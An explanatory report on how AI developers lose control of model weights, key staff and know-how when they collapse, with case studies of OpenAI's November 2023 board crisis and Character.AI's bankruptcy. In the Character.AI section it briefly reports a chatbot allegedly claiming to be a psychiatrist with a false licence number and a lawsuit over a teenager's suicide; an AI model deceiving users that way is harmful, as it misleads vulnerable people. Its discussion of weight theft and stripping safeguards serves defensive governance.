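# Keeping control of AI model weights and key staff when a developer collapses

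## What an AI developer can lose when it breaks down

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and sells access to them or gives them away. Those whose models are at or near the highest current level of capability, usually called frontier developers, depend on trained models, staff who know how to run and secure them, and large numbers of specialised computers. A developer can lose control of all of these within days. Its board and staff may clash, its researchers may leave together, it may run out of money, a government may bar its staff from working, or a fire may close its buildings. Other companies fail in the same ways, but a failed developer's model still works for anyone who has a copy and the hardware to run it.

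### Model weights and where the copies sit

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running vast amounts of text through the model and adjusting them little by little to improve the output.

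Weights are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using finished weights is much cheaper, at a computing cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, a thief would need only the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. Far more employees know the architecture than handle the weights, and an outsider might be able to infer it from the weights.

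A developer with customers needs more than one copy of its model weights. The training cluster holds the current version and usually several earlier ones. Each group of machines that answers customers' requests has to load the weights, and backups add more copies. Other companies hold some copies too. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, rent models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon's cloud business copies each delivered model into accounts run by its staff, with one account per developer in each region, and the developer has no access to these accounts. AWS describes what it copies as "inference and training software", which in practice must include the weights, since the model could not answer a request without them.

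Governments hold copies too. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that three national laboratories share. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. If OpenAI closed, that copy would still be in New Mexico, on a network that most of OpenAI's staff presumably cannot reach.

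A thief who steals model weights takes a copy and leaves the originals in place, so the owner learns of the theft only if someone noticed the transfer or if the copy turns up in use. RAND notes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or block. Copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about four and a half hours, which is long enough for an alarm to go off. But someone has to be on shift to answer it, and in a collapse that person may already have resigned. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024; it cites press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

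The buyer of a failed developer cannot be sure that it holds the only copies of the weights. A sale transfers title but does not delete the copy at a cloud host or on a former engineer's drive, and the seller can at best promise that it knows of no others. RAND advises developers to gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because most other protections depend on this and a single forgotten copy on a weakly guarded machine can defeat strong security everywhere else. A developer that has done this can at least give a buyer or a court an inventory. An inventory does not help once a copy reaches the public internet. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can recall published weights, and that anyone who downloads them can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further.

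### Ownership, right to use, access and know-how

Custody of weights means practical control over who can read, copy, run or delete them. A healthy company has both custody and legal ownership of its weights, so people have little reason to distinguish the two. When a company collapses, one party can end up with custody while another has legal ownership.

Legal ownership is the claim a court would enforce. It normally belongs to the developer and, after a sale, to the buyer. A contractual right to use lets someone else run or adapt the model on agreed terms, as Microsoft can with OpenAI's models. Technical access is having working passwords, encryption keys and a network route to the machines. Know-how is what people must understand to run the model safely: which filters it needs, what ordinary traffic looks like, which warnings matter, and how to shut the system down without losing the records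 of what it did.

Bedrock already separates these in normal times. The developer owns the model but cannot access Amazon's copy, while Amazon has access to that copy and a right to use it but did not build the model. Someone can also have access without any right to use a model. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put Meta's openly released models to military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it, and conclude that technical access is a more pressing concern than licence terms. A court-appointed official running a bankrupt developer might have full legal authority over the weights but no means of accessing them. Researchers who have just resigned may have the know-how but no access to the weights or legal right to use them.

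Know-how is the hardest of the four to hand over. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, contrasts weights, which a company can centralise on secured servers, with design knowledge, which is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. The study covers how to build better models rather than how to run existing ones safely, but there is little reason to think that operating knowledge is any less scattered. A buyer who receives the servers and the documents will probably find that some of that knowledge left with the staff.

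A group of 20 people with access to model weights is easier to watch than a group of 200, but a collapsing developer could also much more easily lose all of them in one afternoon. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with authorised access to the low tens. Others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Neither side was addressing the risk of losing those people in a collapse.

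Separation also limits what a developer can do about a dangerous model. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe emergency measures ranging from blocking a single user to withdrawing and destroying the model. The developer must still control the model to use any of them, so they urge developers to take particular care where partners hold the weights. A partner's copy can keep running even after the developer has destroyed all of its own.

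### Five kinds of breakdown

In a leadership dispute, the first thing a developer loses is clear authority. Its systems and passwords still work and its staff are still there, but two people may each claim the right to give orders. A security engineer who receives contradictory instructions about the weights has no sure way to tell which are valid. Boards discuss dismissals in private, so most employees may have no warning. The parties to the dispute have the most notice, and also the most reason to secure access for their own side.

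When many employees leave at once, the company loses their know-how first and, soon after, the staff to cover night shifts. How much warning it gets depends on employment law and the mood among staff. Employees in most of the United States can resign without notice, but open letters or a rival's job offers tend to precede a sizeable walkout. The company then urgently needs to cancel the leavers' access and to persuade some of them to stay long enough to explain their work, but each task makes the other harder.

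Insolvency, the inability to pay debts as they fall due, usually gives the longest warning, often months, though perhaps only to the finance department. Care is likely to slip well before the money runs out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists financial distress among the conditions that distort a firm's incentive to take precautions. It also lists what lawyers call judgment-proofness, which means that a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent that harm. Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the argument is economic theory without data on security budgets. Applied to model weights, it suggests that a developer short of cash will put off replacing a departed security engineer long before it misses a payment to its cloud host, so protection may already be weak by the time a court is involved.

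A government order can take away a developer's permission to serve a model, or to let certain employees work on it, even though the weights, machines and staff all remain in place. The order may take effect on delivery, so the company should expect to have hours at most to comply. Complying can be awkward, since the barred employees may include those who know how to change the access lists.

Physical emergencies first disrupt power, cooling and network links. A developer may have days to prepare for a hurricane or an advancing army, but it will have no warning of an earthquake. Ordinary disaster planning handles physical emergencies better than other kinds of breakdown, because a second copy of the weights in another city survives the loss of the first. Replacing the computers takes far longer than restoring the files. Disks left in an evacuated building are also a security risk, because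 no guards remain to protect them.

One breakdown often causes another. Unpaid staff leave, and staff who have lost confidence in the board may leave too. A developer that plans for only one of the five breakdowns will probably face a second within a week.

### Continuity, succession and insider threat

Business continuity means keeping essential functions running through a disruption, or restoring them before the damage becomes intolerable. Much of the standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Contingency Planning for Information Systems* (2010) advises federal agencies to start with a formal policy that gives planners authority, then rank their functions by importance, put preventive measures in place, choose recovery methods, write the plan, test it and keep it up to date. Recovery may mean moving to an alternate site, using other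 equipment or doing the work by hand. NIST also recommends that staff train until they can carry out their roles without the written plan, which may be unavailable for the first few hours of a disruption.

Such a plan is built around two numbers. NIST's *RTO* defines the recovery time objective as how long a function can be down before the organisation's mission suffers. VITA's *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)*, an entry in the glossary of Virginia's state IT agency, defines it as the period within which a function must be restored after an outage. NIST's *RPO* defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data, and VITA's *Recovery Point Objective (RPO)* also describes it as the longest tolerable period of lost data. A company that backs up every midnight will lose twelve hours of work if its disks fail at noon, and it has to decide whether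 it can tolerate that loss.

How much recent data an AI developer can tolerate losing depends on the kind of data. Finished weights do not change, so an old backup is as good as a new one. A model still in training changes constantly, so a failure loses all the computing done since the last save. The limit should be strictest for access logs, close to zero, because they may be the only evidence that somebody copied the weights.

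Continuity also conflicts with security, because planners want spare copies of the weights in several places and RAND wants them in as few as possible. At the highest of RAND's five grades of protection, the developer keeps no other way to recover a lost key, so the weights may be lost if the people holding the keys are gone.

NIST's process is also limited here because it needs a policy that senior management backs and somebody to activate the plan when trouble comes. Management is still in place to do that after a server fails, but may not be after a boardroom split. A succession plan prepares for this by listing who takes over each role if the holder is gone, and which access rights go with the role. Companies can easily forget the access rights, but a new head of security needs the credentials to do the job.

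Insider threat is the risk that people with legitimate access harm the organisation. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones, so it covers an engineer who copies files to a home computer to keep them safe during a crisis. Former staff can also be insiders, because CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* counts anyone who "has or had" authorised access or knowledge. CISA has since updated its guide for employers, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists involuntary employee separations among the additions.

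### What cannot lapse for a day

A hypothetical AI developer has 500 staff. It trains models in one data centre, and serves customers and stores backups in a second. A cloud host also sells access to the model those customers use, from its own accounts. On Monday the board dismisses the chief executive, and by Tuesday evening 200 people have resigned. The company could stop research, recruitment and sales for a fortnight with little harm to anyone outside it, but it would need to keep access control, monitoring, incident response, payroll and power running.

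The 200 leavers hold passwords, badges and keys, which the company needs to cancel that evening. Suppose that four administrators can change permissions and three of them have resigned. The fourth can still make the changes, but nobody is left to check her work, and a mistake could lock out the people who stayed. If the company requires two administrators to approve every change, which is normally a sensible rule, she cannot act at all. If she leaves too, the company can neither revoke the leavers' access nor give access to their replacements.

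Staffing one monitoring seat around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes just over four people on 40-hour weeks, or five after allowing for illness and holidays. The developer had ten people for two seats. Six have gone, and the remaining four can cover 160 hours a week, slightly less than one seat, if none of them falls ill. They also cannot monitor the host's copy, because on a service that works like Bedrock the developer has no access to the logs. Any monitoring there is up to the host.

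Someone must also be able to restrict or switch off the model at any hour. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to settle in advance who can make that decision and what should trigger it. In this case the plan names the chief executive, whom the board dismissed on Monday. Even a valid shutdown order would stop only the developer's own machines. The host's copy would keep answering customers until someone who knew whom to call persuaded the host to stop it, and the contract would need to give the developer the right to ask.

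How long a developer can go without payroll depends on when payday falls. Risky Thinking's *Recovery Time Objective*, a consultant's glossary entry, gives two weeks as an example of a tolerable payroll outage, against two days for processing sales orders. Two weeks is reasonable between paydays. But if payday is Wednesday, a missed payment gives the 300 people who stayed, including the night-shift monitors and the data-centre guards, reason to doubt that the company can keep its promises.

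In a power cut, the weights would stay on the disks, but the service would stop. The cameras, electronic door locks and machines that record who accesses what would also stop working unless they had their own power supply. NIST lists uninterruptible power supplies and generators among the standard preventive measures. The batteries in an uninterruptible supply typically last minutes, long enough for the generators to start. The generators then run for as long as someone with the authority to pay for fuel keeps ordering it.

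## OpenAI in November 2023: a dismissal and a threatened mass resignation

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within three days nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Altman returned after five days and most of the staff stayed, so OpenAI never had to run and protect its models without them.

Much of the detail emerged only in 2026, through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and Altman of abandoning their non-profit mission. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the owner of the machines its models ran on, was a co-defendant. Witnesses testified under oath in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, but they had their own conduct to defend. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The documents from the case are also a partial record. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed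 more than 200 of them, noted that the latest batch had been selected to support Musk's claims.

### The five days

OpenAI's board had six members, according to a list Time published that weekend. Two of them, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ran the business. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, from a research centre at Georgetown University. These four voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to the trial report in Piedmont Exedra.

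On the evening of Thursday 16 November the four told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. She called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon on Friday that he was dismissed. The board immediately announced the dismissal online. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours. GeekWire reported that Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had also resigned by that night.

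On Saturday the board discussed Altman's return with him while Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new company that could employ him and his colleagues. The talks stalled on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati as chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. On Monday the staff sent the board a letter demanding that the directors resign. Sutskever signed it, although he had voted for the dismissal. On Tuesday, 21 November, Altman and the remaining directors agreed on a new board, and OpenAI announced his return late that night, California time.

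### Counting the signatures

Reports of how many people signed the letter differ, mainly because the list grew throughout Monday. An early report in Fortune (2023) gave more than 500 of about 700 employees, and Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* gave more than 500 of roughly 770. Vance, Ludlow and Savov's *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* reported about 600. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 of 770 by the end of the day. Another figure, 743 of 778, was probably taken at a slightly different time, with employees counted differently.

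By either of the last two counts, at least 95 per cent of the staff had signed. The number who had not was 23 by one count and 35 by the other. At five people for each post staffed around the clock, 23 people could cover four posts, provided they had the right skills.

But the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone, as quoted in Fortune (2023). Some people also had money at stake. Fortune reported that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, explained that employees had been hoping to sell their profit shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and that investors were threatening to pull out. Some signatories may therefore have cared more about the share sale than about Altman. That would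 not have made them less likely to leave, since the shares would have lost most of their value if OpenAI had fallen apart.

### Authority, machines and know-how

The board had formal authority. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a seat on the non-profit's board. Not everyone accepted that the board's decision was valid. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, reproduced a post by the investor Vinod Khosla asking whether the board meeting had been legal and whether the directors had given proper notice of it. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting, so the decision was probably valid.

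OpenAI relied entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, Kahn wrote, and could not easily move elsewhere because the necessary chips were scarce. Microsoft had also paid only a fraction of the $13 billion it had committed. Kahn thought Nadella could threaten to withhold the rest and cut off the computers, and could do serious damage before OpenAI's lawyers reached a court. Time recalled an interview from earlier that year in which Altman suggested that Microsoft could control OpenAI only by unplugging the servers, and said he believed it would honour its contract.

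The staff had the working accounts and most of the know-how. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and by Monday he had changed sides. The other three had the legal right to give orders about the weights, but the employees they would have needed to carry out those orders were demanding their resignation.

If the staff had left, only Microsoft could have run the models at short notice. Windows Central quotes Nadella as saying at the time that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability", and that its customers need not worry if OpenAI disappeared the next day. In the same interview, according to Outlook Business' *Satya Nadella's Statement On OpenAI's Importance Ignites Debate on Social Media*, he described Microsoft as "below them, above them, and around them", because it built the infrastructure and tools and tuned the low-level code that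 ran on the chips. When Musk's lawyer put the remark to him in May 2026, Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, not about control of the company. He said "It all just doesn't disappear. We have agency", and that Microsoft would still have had its position in that technology if OpenAI had imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

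Nadella's claim is believable for the models that already existed, because Microsoft had the data centres, a licence and its own engineers working on the systems. It is less convincing for later models. In the same testimony, GeekWire reported, Nadella said that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI, because it could not build two supercomputers and had to choose between OpenAI and its own AI teams. In 2023 he was also talking to nervous customers, so he had good reason to sound confident. He did not explain how Microsoft would have replaced the people who knew OpenAI's safety filters and warning signs, though Microsoft presumably expected to hire most of them by the end of the week.

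### Microsoft's rights in the models

Microsoft obtained its rights in three deals, in 2019, 2021 and 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra's summary of Nadella's testimony, Microsoft had an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's technology and sell products based on it, though OpenAI could also sell its own. The summary says Microsoft also received OpenAI's know-how, could place 20 full-time employees inside the company and had a say in "major decisions". An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the filings, lists mergers and dissolution among these decisions. They needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it effectively had a veto.

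One clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft favoured the board, but it would have been of little use in November 2023. Microsoft had no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's board decided when that had happened. Declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models, but Microsoft would have kept the ones it already had, including GPT-4. The directors would also have struggled to persuade a court that OpenAI had reached AGI in the same week that its staff threatened to resign.

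The companies have since rewritten these terms twice. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would cover models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to research intellectual property, which covers OpenAI's confidential methods and models meant only for internal use or research, end in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. This category excludes other model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those. Microsoft therefore has a weaker contractual claim to take over an unreleased model in OpenAI's laboratory, which may be more capable than anything on sale, than to take over the model behind ChatGPT.

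Microsoft still described its licence as exclusive in a later joint statement with OpenAI. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that made the licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI serve all its products from any cloud provider.

| | November 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, though OpenAI could sell its own products | Exclusive until AGI; rights run through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
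| Models made after AGI | Excluded | Included, with safety guardrails | No AGI condition announced |
| Who determines that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an independent panel | No change announced |
| Where OpenAI may serve its models | Microsoft's cloud | Products sold through a programming interface mostly on Microsoft's cloud; others anywhere | Any cloud |

Losing exclusivity does not reduce what Microsoft could do if OpenAI collapsed. Its licence would still survive a dispute with the board, and the directors can no longer end its access to later models by declaring AGI. But other companies may now hold rights as well, and more hosts can store the weights. Six days after the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that using several providers makes the company more resilient,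 GeekWire noted. She is surely right about keeping ChatGPT online, but in a repeat of November 2023, someone would have to ask several hosts, rather than one, who had access to the weights.

### The subsidiary for OpenAI's staff

At 8.25 on Saturday evening, about 32 hours after the dismissal, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Altman replied "kk". Smith wrote that the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), was complete and that Microsoft could file the papers when the state office in Washington opened on Monday.

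Some accounts of the testimony make the preparations sound faster or more advanced. The American Bazaar reports that the legal work was finished within 24 hours, and NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* states that Microsoft had already established the subsidiary by the morning after the dismissal. The message that GeekWire quotes is better evidence because Smith wrote it at the time, and it describes a company that Microsoft had not yet registered.

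Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, which Nadella confirmed in a deposition. The money would have matched their pay and unvested equity. The total comes to about $32 million for each of 770 people and is almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. Microsoft already had a licence to the models and owned the machines, so the figure is a rough measure of what it thought the staff's know-how was worth, or at least of what it would pay to keep that know-how from its rivals. Nadella said in the deposition that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to leave and join the competition. Large companies have since completed licence-and-hire deals with smaller developers, hiring the key people and licensing the technology without buying the company.

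Microsoft's offer also made OpenAI's collapse more likely. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat to leave, according to California Insider. Without it, 700 people would have had to look for new jobs separately, and many would probably have waited. Hetzner reported that Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI, but only Microsoft could hire the staff together and give them the machines they already used and a licence to the models they had built.

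### The service and the weights that weekend

Nadella testified that his first priority was continuity for Microsoft's customers and that he tried to reassure them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Time reported that companies were hurriedly looking at alternatives such as Meta's Llama models, and quoted the head of a start-up, Amr Awadallah, who wanted Microsoft to state publicly that everything was stable. OpenAI's offices were closed all that week, so any staff who kept the service running presumably worked from home.

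Much less has been reported about security. The American Bazaar reported that one of Microsoft's first questions was whether fraud or a security problem lay behind the dismissal, and that the board never gave it a clear explanation. Neither GeekWire's long account of the filings nor the trial reports in Courthouse News and Piedmont Exedra mention whether OpenAI cancelled Brockman's and Pachocki's access when they resigned, whether anyone limited copying of the weights, or who was watching for large transfers. OpenAI may have taken all of these precautions. The trial concerned a charity's mission and the money invested in it, so the lawyers had little reason to ask about them.

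The staff's plan to join Microsoft probably made theft less likely. Microsoft already had the right to use GPT-4, so engineers moving there did not need to take a copy. If they had been leaving for a company without a licence, they would have had more reason to take something with them, and OpenAI would have had to restrict the access of nearly everyone who kept its systems running.

### Whether the board had a plan

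The directors had reasons for dismissing Altman, but their announcement said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that former directors testified at the trial about his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Sutskever had prepared a report for the other directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Murati testified that Altman once told her, falsely in her view, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Altman told the same court that he believed he was completely trustworthy. In an email to colleagues that weekend, published by Internal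 Tech Emails (2026), Scott described the matter as a worsening conflict between Sutskever and his boss.

According to the staff letter, the directors told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A non-profit that exists to make AI benefit humanity may reasonably decide that its own company has become a danger, though the same statement would sound reckless from the board of an ordinary business. The board reportedly approached Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined.

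Both ideas depended on who had custody of the models. If OpenAI had closed that week, its models would have stayed on Microsoft's servers under Microsoft's licence, and most of its researchers would have joined Microsoft. The directors would have destroyed the only body through which they could restrain the work, which would have continued elsewhere. Toner seems to have concluded this at the time, since she testified that Microsoft's job offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. Microsoft could also have blocked the merger if the approval rights in the 2019 memo still applied. They probably did, because a Microsoft executive testified that those rights covered OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

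Nadella saw the board's conduct as "amateur city". The directors had not warned their largest investor in time for it to prepare, and he could not get specific reasons from them afterwards. The staff were harsher in their letter, which InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes at length. They called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and complained that the board had replaced Murati within two days, against the company's interests. Sutskever himself came to fear that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to bring Altman back "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

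The directors may have been right about Altman, but their critics have a strong case that they were unprepared to remove him. A board willing to let its company close should know beforehand what will happen to the models, and nothing in the testimony suggests that these directors had settled that with Microsoft.

### What a succession plan could have changed

OpenAI's founders had discussed succession six years earlier. Altman testified that in 2017, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company, Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to that control when he died. According to Bloomberg's report of the testimony, Musk replied that he had not thought about it much and might pass it to his children.

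By 2023 the board had Murati in mind as a successor, but she had less than a day to prepare and was soon working to bring Altman back. A prepared plan would have named someone who had already agreed to take over. Asking an executive to stand ready for Altman's dismissal could have alerted him to it, but boards can avoid this risk by naming a deputy for any absence, including illness, long before there is a dispute. A deputy who agrees to cover for a sick chief executive may still refuse to replace a dismissed one, so the plan would also have needed a second candidate, preferably one who did not owe their job to the first.

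The plan could have protected the weights better by freezing all permissions to copy them at noon on Friday, whoever claimed to be in charge, and requiring a security officer at OpenAI and another at Microsoft to approve any exception. Neither side would have lost anything from the freeze, so both could have agreed to it in advance. It would also have given engineers a simple answer to contradictory orders. Microsoft would have had to take part because it ran the machines, and the same agreement could have committed it to keep serving OpenAI's customers for a month, whoever won.

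It is harder to see how any plan could have kept the staff. They were loyal to Altman, their shares were worth far more with him in place, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. A promise by Microsoft not to hire them would have weakened their threat to resign, but agreements between employers not to recruit each other's staff can breach US competition law. The board might have persuaded some of them by explaining its reasons in more detail, although it had already lost most of their goodwill through two days of silence. With better preparation, the directors would probably still have had to take Altman back, but they could have protected the weights and the service during the dispute.

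### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined. Microsoft influenced the selection but had no formal power over it. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Google and Amazon. One was Diane Greene, the former Google Cloud chief, whom GeekWire identified as the candidate Scott had given a "strong, strong no". According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft also suggested 13 or 14 candidates, none of whom OpenAI chose at first. When a lawyer asked Nadella what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its views, he answered, "None." For a time Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on the board.

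OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024 it announced that the firm had found Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board that month, and three new directors joined with him. One of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, was one of the people Microsoft had suggested.

The larger change came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Next Web reported that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 per cent of the company, while Microsoft held 27 per cent. By May 2026 the foundation's board had eight members including Altman, and seven of them also made up the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the foundation's AI safety committee but would have no vote if the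 company's directors again dismissed a chief executive. A serious dispute among the other seven would divide both boards at the same time.

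## Character.AI from 2024 to 2026: staff hired away, then bankruptcy

Character.AI is an American start-up, much smaller than OpenAI, whose users chat with invented characters and with imitations of celebrities and historical figures. It lost its key people twice, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together for a larger company but stayed. Google hired Character.AI's two founders and about 30 researchers in August 2024, and Disney hired most of the remaining staff in September 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its staff, tools, models and user records are now going to different places, and a court has to approve who gets what.

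### Google's licence-and-hire deal

Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. In 2024 Google hired them back and licensed some of the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Shazeer now helps lead work on Gemini, Google's flagship model, and De Freitas is a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its staff instead of buying the company. In this kind of deal, which the press often calls a reverse acquihire, the start-up keeps its name, customers, debts and own copy of the technology. The larger company hopes to avoid the start-up's lawsuits. TecnoAndroid's *Character.AI in bancarotta* explains that the larger company also often argues that it need not notify competition authorities, because no merger has taken place. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale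 or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* counted at least six such deals between early 2024 and August 2025, and noted that they often left the start-ups struggling to survive.

Character.AI still owned its models after the deal and could run them, but many of the people who knew how to build the next ones now worked for Google. About 100 employees remained. Days after the announcement, they met at a resort in Napa, California, and questioned their interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, about the company's future, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025). Perella had been the company's chief lawyer until that week.

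Despite the arrangement, Google faced a lawsuit from the family of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after long exchanges with one of Character.AI's chatbots. Google replied that it was a separate company and that the boy had died before it signed the deal. The judge rejected this argument and found enough in the family's case to treat Google as a possible accomplice, according to Infobae's *Disney pagará USD 20 millones a Character.AI por una licencia* (2026). In early 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle this lawsuit and several similar ones.

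Windsurf, which made software for programmers, went through the same kind of deal in July 2025. Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence and hired the company's leaders. Within days Cognition, another developer of coding tools, bought the rest of the company for an undisclosed price, taking on its customers and remaining engineers, whereas Character.AI carried on alone for two years. Cognition also had an easier decision than any buyer of Character.AI, because Windsurf was not facing lawsuits over harm to children.

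### A company running on other developers' models

Character.AI stopped developing its own large models after the founders left. PYMNTS reported that by August 2025 it relied on models from DeepSeek, Meta and others, whose weights anyone can download. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* quotes Character.AI's new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as saying that the company "gave up" on its founders' aim of building artificial general intelligence. Using published models saved the cost of training, but running them still cost millions of dollars a month. Revenue was then about $30 million a year.

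Character.AI had kept its weights in 2024, but newer models soon overtake old ones, and it no longer had the staff or money to keep up.

Character.AI was therefore not a frontier developer when it collapsed. The models it is now selling are probably mostly adapted versions of published ones, perhaps with some older models of its own. A thief who copied them would have gained little beyond what was already free to download. The case tests the legal procedure and shows what happens to a model's operators when their employer runs out of money. It does not show how well a bankrupt company would guard weights that a foreign intelligence service wanted, or what a buyer would pay for them.

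### Disney hires the staff before the bankruptcy

Character.AI tried to sell itself before it filed for bankruptcy. Its investment banker approached 28 parties, according to the National Law Review, an American legal news site. They liked the product and its users, but the lawsuits and investigations deterred them. Kentucky had sued in January 2026, accusing the company of putting engagement ahead of children's safety. Pennsylvania sued in May, after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a false licence number.

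By late summer the managers doubted the company could survive losing more employees. Its lawyer, Erin Fay, later told the court that staff had been excited about the product but had "lost faith in the company's trajectory", as reported in CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The bankruptcy would have been much harder to manage if the staff had left first, because nobody could have kept the service running for a buyer.

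In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters without permission. A year later, on 18 September 2026, Disney paid Character.AI a nonrefundable $5.5 million and a refundable deposit of $2 million. It hired 66 of the 86 employees, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, and made Anand its chief technology officer. It also agreed to let some of these people keep Character.AI's service running for five months. Character.AI described this as a way to "safely operate" the platform for a limited time, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026).

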